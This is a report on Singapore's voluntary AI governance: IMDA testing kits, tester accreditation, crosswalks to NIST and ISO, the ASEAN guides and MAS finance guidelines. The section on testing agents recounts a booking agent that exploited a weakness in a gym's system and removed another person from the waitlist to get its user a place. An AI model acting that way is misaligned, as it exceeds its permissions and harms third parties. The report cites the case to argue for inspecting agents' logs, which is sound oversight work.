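Changi General Hospital had built an application that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts eight key facts, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it widely without having a person verify every summary. It already scored the summaries' quality automatically but doubted that the scores matched a doctor's judgement.

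The consultancy SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports, for which the hospital and its medical experts had prepared correct answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe first compared the extracted facts, such as the number and size of polyps, with the experts' facts, and then compared the final recommendation with theirs. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code, which could work out the recommendation that should follow from the extracted facts. This reduced the need to use a language model as a judge.

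In some cases the application got the facts wrong but still made the right recommendation, which can happen when several findings lead to the same advice. For example, a guideline might call for an early return visit if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. If a patient has both, an application that miscounts the polyps will still give the correct advice as long as it reads the large one properly. The same mistake would lead to wrong advice for a patient with many small polyps, but a test that checks only recommendations would miss the fault unless its cases included such a patient.

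The test itself was flawed because SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases and 100 reports were too few to reflect how much such documents vary. The work took about 30 hours of staff time. The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the application came close to working without human checks.

The pilot continued from July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, the two programmes had together tested 30 applications from 14 sectors (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). The newer cases in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* include a chatbot for children and agents that do financial accounting. Singapore's regulators may observe a test unless the participant refuses.

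### The Starter Kit for language-model applications

IMDA turned the lessons of the pilot into its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in January 2026 after more than 60 companies had commented. The kit is voluntary and expands on the testing and assurance dimension of the Generative AI Framework. A firm identifies the risks that matter, sets a threshold for each, runs the tests, and judges whether the application has met the thresholds. The consultation draft covered four risks, and version 1.0 added bias in decision making.

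| Risk | What to test in the application's output | Parts to test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether it answers correctly in its own field and avoids inventing answers outside it | Retrieval of documents |
| Bias in decision making | Whether results differ between groups, or change when only a personal attribute changes | Model, instructions, input filters |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, instructions |
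| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Whether it resists attacks typed by a user or hidden in material it reads | Filters, instructions |

IMDA recommends testing an AI application's individual components even when its output looks right, because a chatbot may retrieve irrelevant documents and still happen to answer correctly.

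Firms can use public benchmarks where these fit. In January 2026, IMDA's recommended list had only one ready-to-use benchmark for harmful content, and it was designed for a Western context. IMDA was still developing its benchmarks for Singapore's facts, law and standards of acceptable content. It recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or sensitive depends on the application.

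IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is high. Tests of this size find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an application fails once per 100 answers on average, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no failures.

For much rarer faults, IMDA repeats Guardrails AI's estimate in the pilot report that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low. If failures occur independently, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens IMDA's argument that firms cannot find rare faults just by running many prompts and should add red teaming.

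As in its chatbot guidelines, IMDA sets no universal pass mark, so each firm chooses its own. Systems from two firms can both pass with very different levels of safety, so a customer would need to see the thresholds as well as the results.

### Testing agents

An AI agent can complete its task and still do harm. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes an agent in Australia that a user had asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

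On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a second starter kit, for agents, which complements the Agentic Framework. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

The third step should reveal how the gym agent behaved. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided at each stage, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. They can do this only if the application records those steps. Four of the 17 pairs in the 2025 pilot had already complained of too little detail about what happened inside the application, even though only three of the applications used agents.

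### Accrediting the testers

A firm that hires an outside tester needs a way to tell whether the tester is competent. The Foundation announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and accredited the first five companies on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot. Resaro is also a premier member of the Foundation, so the Foundation has accredited a company that helps support it.

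The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting companies that test AI systems. The Foundation checks a company's testing methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also considers the company's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the company must reapply. It covers specific kinds of testing, so an accredited company is not necessarily qualified to test every AI system.

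The Foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An accredited company tests for an agreed set of risks at one point in time. Its findings do not cover later changes to the system, risks that emerge after the test, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. If a bank had its chatbot tested in March and switched to a new model in April, the March results would no longer apply to the chatbot. The bank would still be responsible for deciding whether to test again.

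## International uptake, binding rules and the critics of a voluntary approach

Singapore's frameworks have influenced other countries. The US standards agency has matched its own guidance to AI Verify, and Southeast Asian governments have adopted most of the frameworks' structure as regional guidance. Both forms of uptake are voluntary, as are Singapore's frameworks.

### Crosswalks to American and international standards

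A company that has completed the AI Verify checklist may also want to follow guidance from other countries. A crosswalk, which is a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks, shows it how far its existing work will help. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The table by NIST (2023) gives AI Verify's items only by number. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024) adds the wording, which makes it possible to read a match in full:

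| NIST category | One matching AI Verify process |
|---|---|
| Govern 1: the organisation has transparent and effective policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks | Transparency 1.1.1: follow PDPC's guidance on the main concepts of data protection law, on accountability and on data protection impact assessments |

The match is loose because following data protection guidance is only a small part of managing AI risks. The crosswalk lists 16 other entries for the same NIST category, on subjects from security to fairness, and some are whole groups of processes.

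The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* cautions that the mapping is not one-to-one and notes that it leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST has no testing software to match. The tests can still be useful to a firm that follows NIST, because NIST suggests comparing a system's error rates across groups of people.

A match therefore shows only that two frameworks address related topics, not that a firm that satisfies one has satisfied the other or that its AI system is safe. This is clearest in the second crosswalk, which NIST (2025) published for its guidance on generative AI. It lists a single AI Verify process on accountability, number 9.10.1, beside 19 NIST actions. A firm that completes that process can't reasonably assume that it has carried out all 19.

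The two crosswalks also use different numbering. In the AI Verify Foundation's current checklist, Transparency 1.1.1 covers writing a policy on communication with consumers, and the item on following data protection law has moved to 1.3.1. A firm that used the 2023 crosswalk with today's checklist would compare the wrong items.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The crosswalk is commercially useful because outside auditors can certify a firm against the standard. But it covers only the controls in the standard's annex, and certification also depends on the main clauses, which require internal audits and management reviews. AI Verify can therefore help a firm prepare for certification but cannot replace it.

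### The ASEAN guides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) borrowed much more. Its digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 at a meeting in Singapore, and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025.

| Subject | Singapore's texts | ASEAN's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two main principles, with a longer list in an annex | Seven, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity |
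| Advice to firms | Four areas, from internal governance to communication | The same four areas |
| Human involvement | Three arrangements, chosen by the probability and severity of harm | The same three, chosen the same way |
| Self-assessment | A separate companion guide | A risk assessment template in an annex |
| Advice to governments | Almost none in the 2020 Framework | Recommendations for each country and for the region |
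| Generative AI | Nine dimensions | The same nine dimensions |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The main addition is the advice to governments, such as setting up a regional working group on AI governance. The overlap shows that Singapore's neighbours found its approach acceptable as a common starting point, but it does not show that companies there follow it. A voluntary text was also the easiest to agree on, because it committed no government to passing a law.

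At least one ASEAN member has since adopted binding rules. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on artificial intelligence in December 2025, less than two years after the ministers endorsed the guide. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, and it sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies that develop, supply and use them. Malaysia's government also said in 2025 that it was drafting AI legislation. Neither country treated the ASEAN guide as a substitute for binding rules.

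### How guidance hardened in finance

Singapore itself has moved towards firmer rules in one sector, finance. In November 2018, two months before PDPC released its first framework, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. Under FEAT, a bank should not systematically disadvantage a group of people unless it can justify doing so. It should hold decisions made with AI to at least the same ethical standard as human decisions. Customers should be able to request an explanation and a review.

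These principles did not explain how a bank could tell whether it was treating people fairly. In 2019, MAS began the Veritas initiative with banks, insurers and technology companies to work this out. The group's first method, published in 2021, covered fairness in credit scoring and marketing. Under this method, a bank describes what the system is for, checks the data and model for bias, measures which groups lose out, justifies any use of personal attributes such as age, and plans how it will monitor the results. Later phases extended the work to the other three principles and produced open-source software.

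In 2024, MAS reviewed how major banks were using AI, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations, which are that institutions oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to their own risks.

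The draft would have given firms 12 months to adapt, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final guidelines allow longer for some parts. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and firms' capabilities. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

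The guidelines do not have the force of law. A firm that breaches MAS guidelines commits no criminal offence and faces no civil penalty, according to the compliance website AML-CFT, but how well it observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of the firm. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* makes the same point about earlier MAS guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk.

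MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* distinguishes regulation, which means legally enforceable rules, including directions and notices, from supervision, which means monitoring how an institution is run. The AI guidelines belong to supervision. MAS could still turn to regulation under a statutory provision reproduced by LawPlayer. If MAS thinks it necessary in the public interest, the provision allows it to make recommendations to financial institutions and issue directions to put them into effect.

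A bank has more reason to follow these guidelines than IMDA's frameworks, because its own supervisor will check whether it does. Conventus Law judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but expected many firms to need major changes to comply.

The guidelines also make financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services even when another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The Generative AI Framework had left this question of accountability to the industry. In the invented case of the retired customer, MAS would therefore hold the bank accountable for the chatbot's false statement, even if the model developer was partly at fault. The bank might then try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract. The customer would still have no claim under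 the guidelines.

### Comparison with binding law

The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, impose legal duties on companies. Their strictest duties apply to uses that could seriously affect people, which the EU calls "high-risk" and South Korea "high-impact". Both categories include systems that decide whether someone gets a loan.

| Question | Singapore's frameworks | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
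|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody. The frameworks advise developers, deployers and governments | Mainly the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and the providers of general-purpose models | Companies that develop AI or use it to offer products and services |
| What must they report? | Nothing beyond what other laws require | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Developers of the largest models must report their safety measures to the ministry |
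| What happens on failure? | No penalty | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Corrective orders, and fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The Act defines a serious incident, which Singapore's 2024 generative AI framework does not. The definition includes death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act also requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident to inform the provider first and then the authorities.

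But a binding law helps only the people it covers, and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice. If the invented bank were in Europe, the Act would require that customers be told they were dealing with a chatbot, but the bank would probably not have to report the customer's loss as an AI incident. The customer would have to rely on ordinary financial and consumer law, much as she would in Singapore.

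She would also gain little from the two EU directives that the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* cited as examples of updated liability law. The European Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an exit charge.

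Binding rules can also be delayed. The EU's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even after that, the country's maximum fine of $20,000 would matter little to a large technology company, although an order to change its product might matter more.

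### Singapore laws that already apply to AI

Singapore has no general AI statute, but several of its laws restrict particular uses of AI:

- The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 applies whenever a private organisation uses personal data in an AI system. PDPC can fine an organisation up to S$1 million, or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher and the turnover exceeds S$10 million. An organisation must also report serious data breaches, and people who suffer loss from some kinds of violation can sue.
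- A 2024 amendment to the election laws bans realistic fake images, audio and video of candidates during an election. The ban covers content that shows a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, whether the maker used AI or simpler editing tools.
- The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 provides for a commission that can order the removal of harmful material, including some deepfakes, and allows victims to sue.
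- The Health Products Act requires companies to register many medical devices, including software that uses AI to diagnose patients.

These laws are strongest where the harm is easy to identify, such as a leaked database or a fake video. They give less help to someone harmed by an inaccurate model. In the earlier credit-scoring example, the creditworthy woman whom the model rejected could use the Personal Data Protection Act to have a wrong record corrected. If her record was accurate and the model was at fault, the Act would not entitle her to a new decision.

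### The government's case and the critics

The government argues that safeguards help people to adopt AI. In September 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore was building safeguards alongside adoption so that people could use the technology with confidence, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). MAS takes a similar view of finance. Its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, called the draft guidelines "proportionate" and "risk-based" and expected them to support responsible innovation, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

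Voluntary guidance is also quick to change. IMDA updated the Agentic Framework four months after launching it, whereas the EU needs new legislation to move a deadline. But Teo's comparison with aviation also supports the case for binding rules, because airlines do not choose which safety rules to follow, and investigators examine serious accidents whether or not the airline agrees.

The most basic criticism of voluntary guidance is that ignoring it has no consequences. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-established professional norms, and can lose their licence or be sued. AI developers have no equivalent, and Mittelstadt argued that they also lack proven methods for turning principles into practice.

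Singapore answers the last point well, because its frameworks, checklists and testing kits consist largely of such methods. Its answer on accountability is weaker. Existing statutes penalise some harms, and MAS can pressure banks, but a firm outside a closely supervised sector can ignore most of the guidance without legal penalty.

Defenders could reply that firms follow the guidance anyway because customers and business partners expect it, but there is little public evidence either way. IMDA has reported that 14.5% of small and medium-sized companies in Singapore used AI in 2024, up from 4.2% a year earlier, and that 62.5% of larger companies did. These figures measure AI use, not use of the frameworks. The testing programmes provide better evidence of that, but by May 2026 they had covered only 30 applications, all from companies that volunteered, while IMDA's percentages imply that thousands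 of companies use AI.

Another concern is industry influence. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN officials had sent a confidential draft of their guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. In Singapore, technology companies are premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, which co-wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. The framework credits discussions with key jurisdictions, international organisations, research communities and leading AI organisations. Consumer groups and trade unions are not on that list, although anyone could respond to the public consultation.

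IMDA can reply that companies know how their systems work and where advice would be impractical. The 2025 pilot supports this, since participants identified problems that an agency would struggle to find alone, such as the shortage of suitable test data. But companies have less reason to point out where the guidance is too lenient.

IMDA is both a promoter and a regulator, so it may hesitate to impose rules that could lead companies to invest outside Singapore. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023) that most states are wary of regulating AI too aggressively, for fear of driving innovation away.

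An agency that both promotes and supervises an industry works closely with companies, so it can learn about new risks early and test its advice on real products. Such an agency can also be a demanding supervisor. MAS's mandate includes developing Singapore as a financial centre, yet it has set firmer expectations for AI than IMDA has. However, MAS already licenses and inspects the firms it oversees, and a bank risks a great deal if it loses MAS's trust. IMDA has no comparable power over most of the companies that deploy AI.
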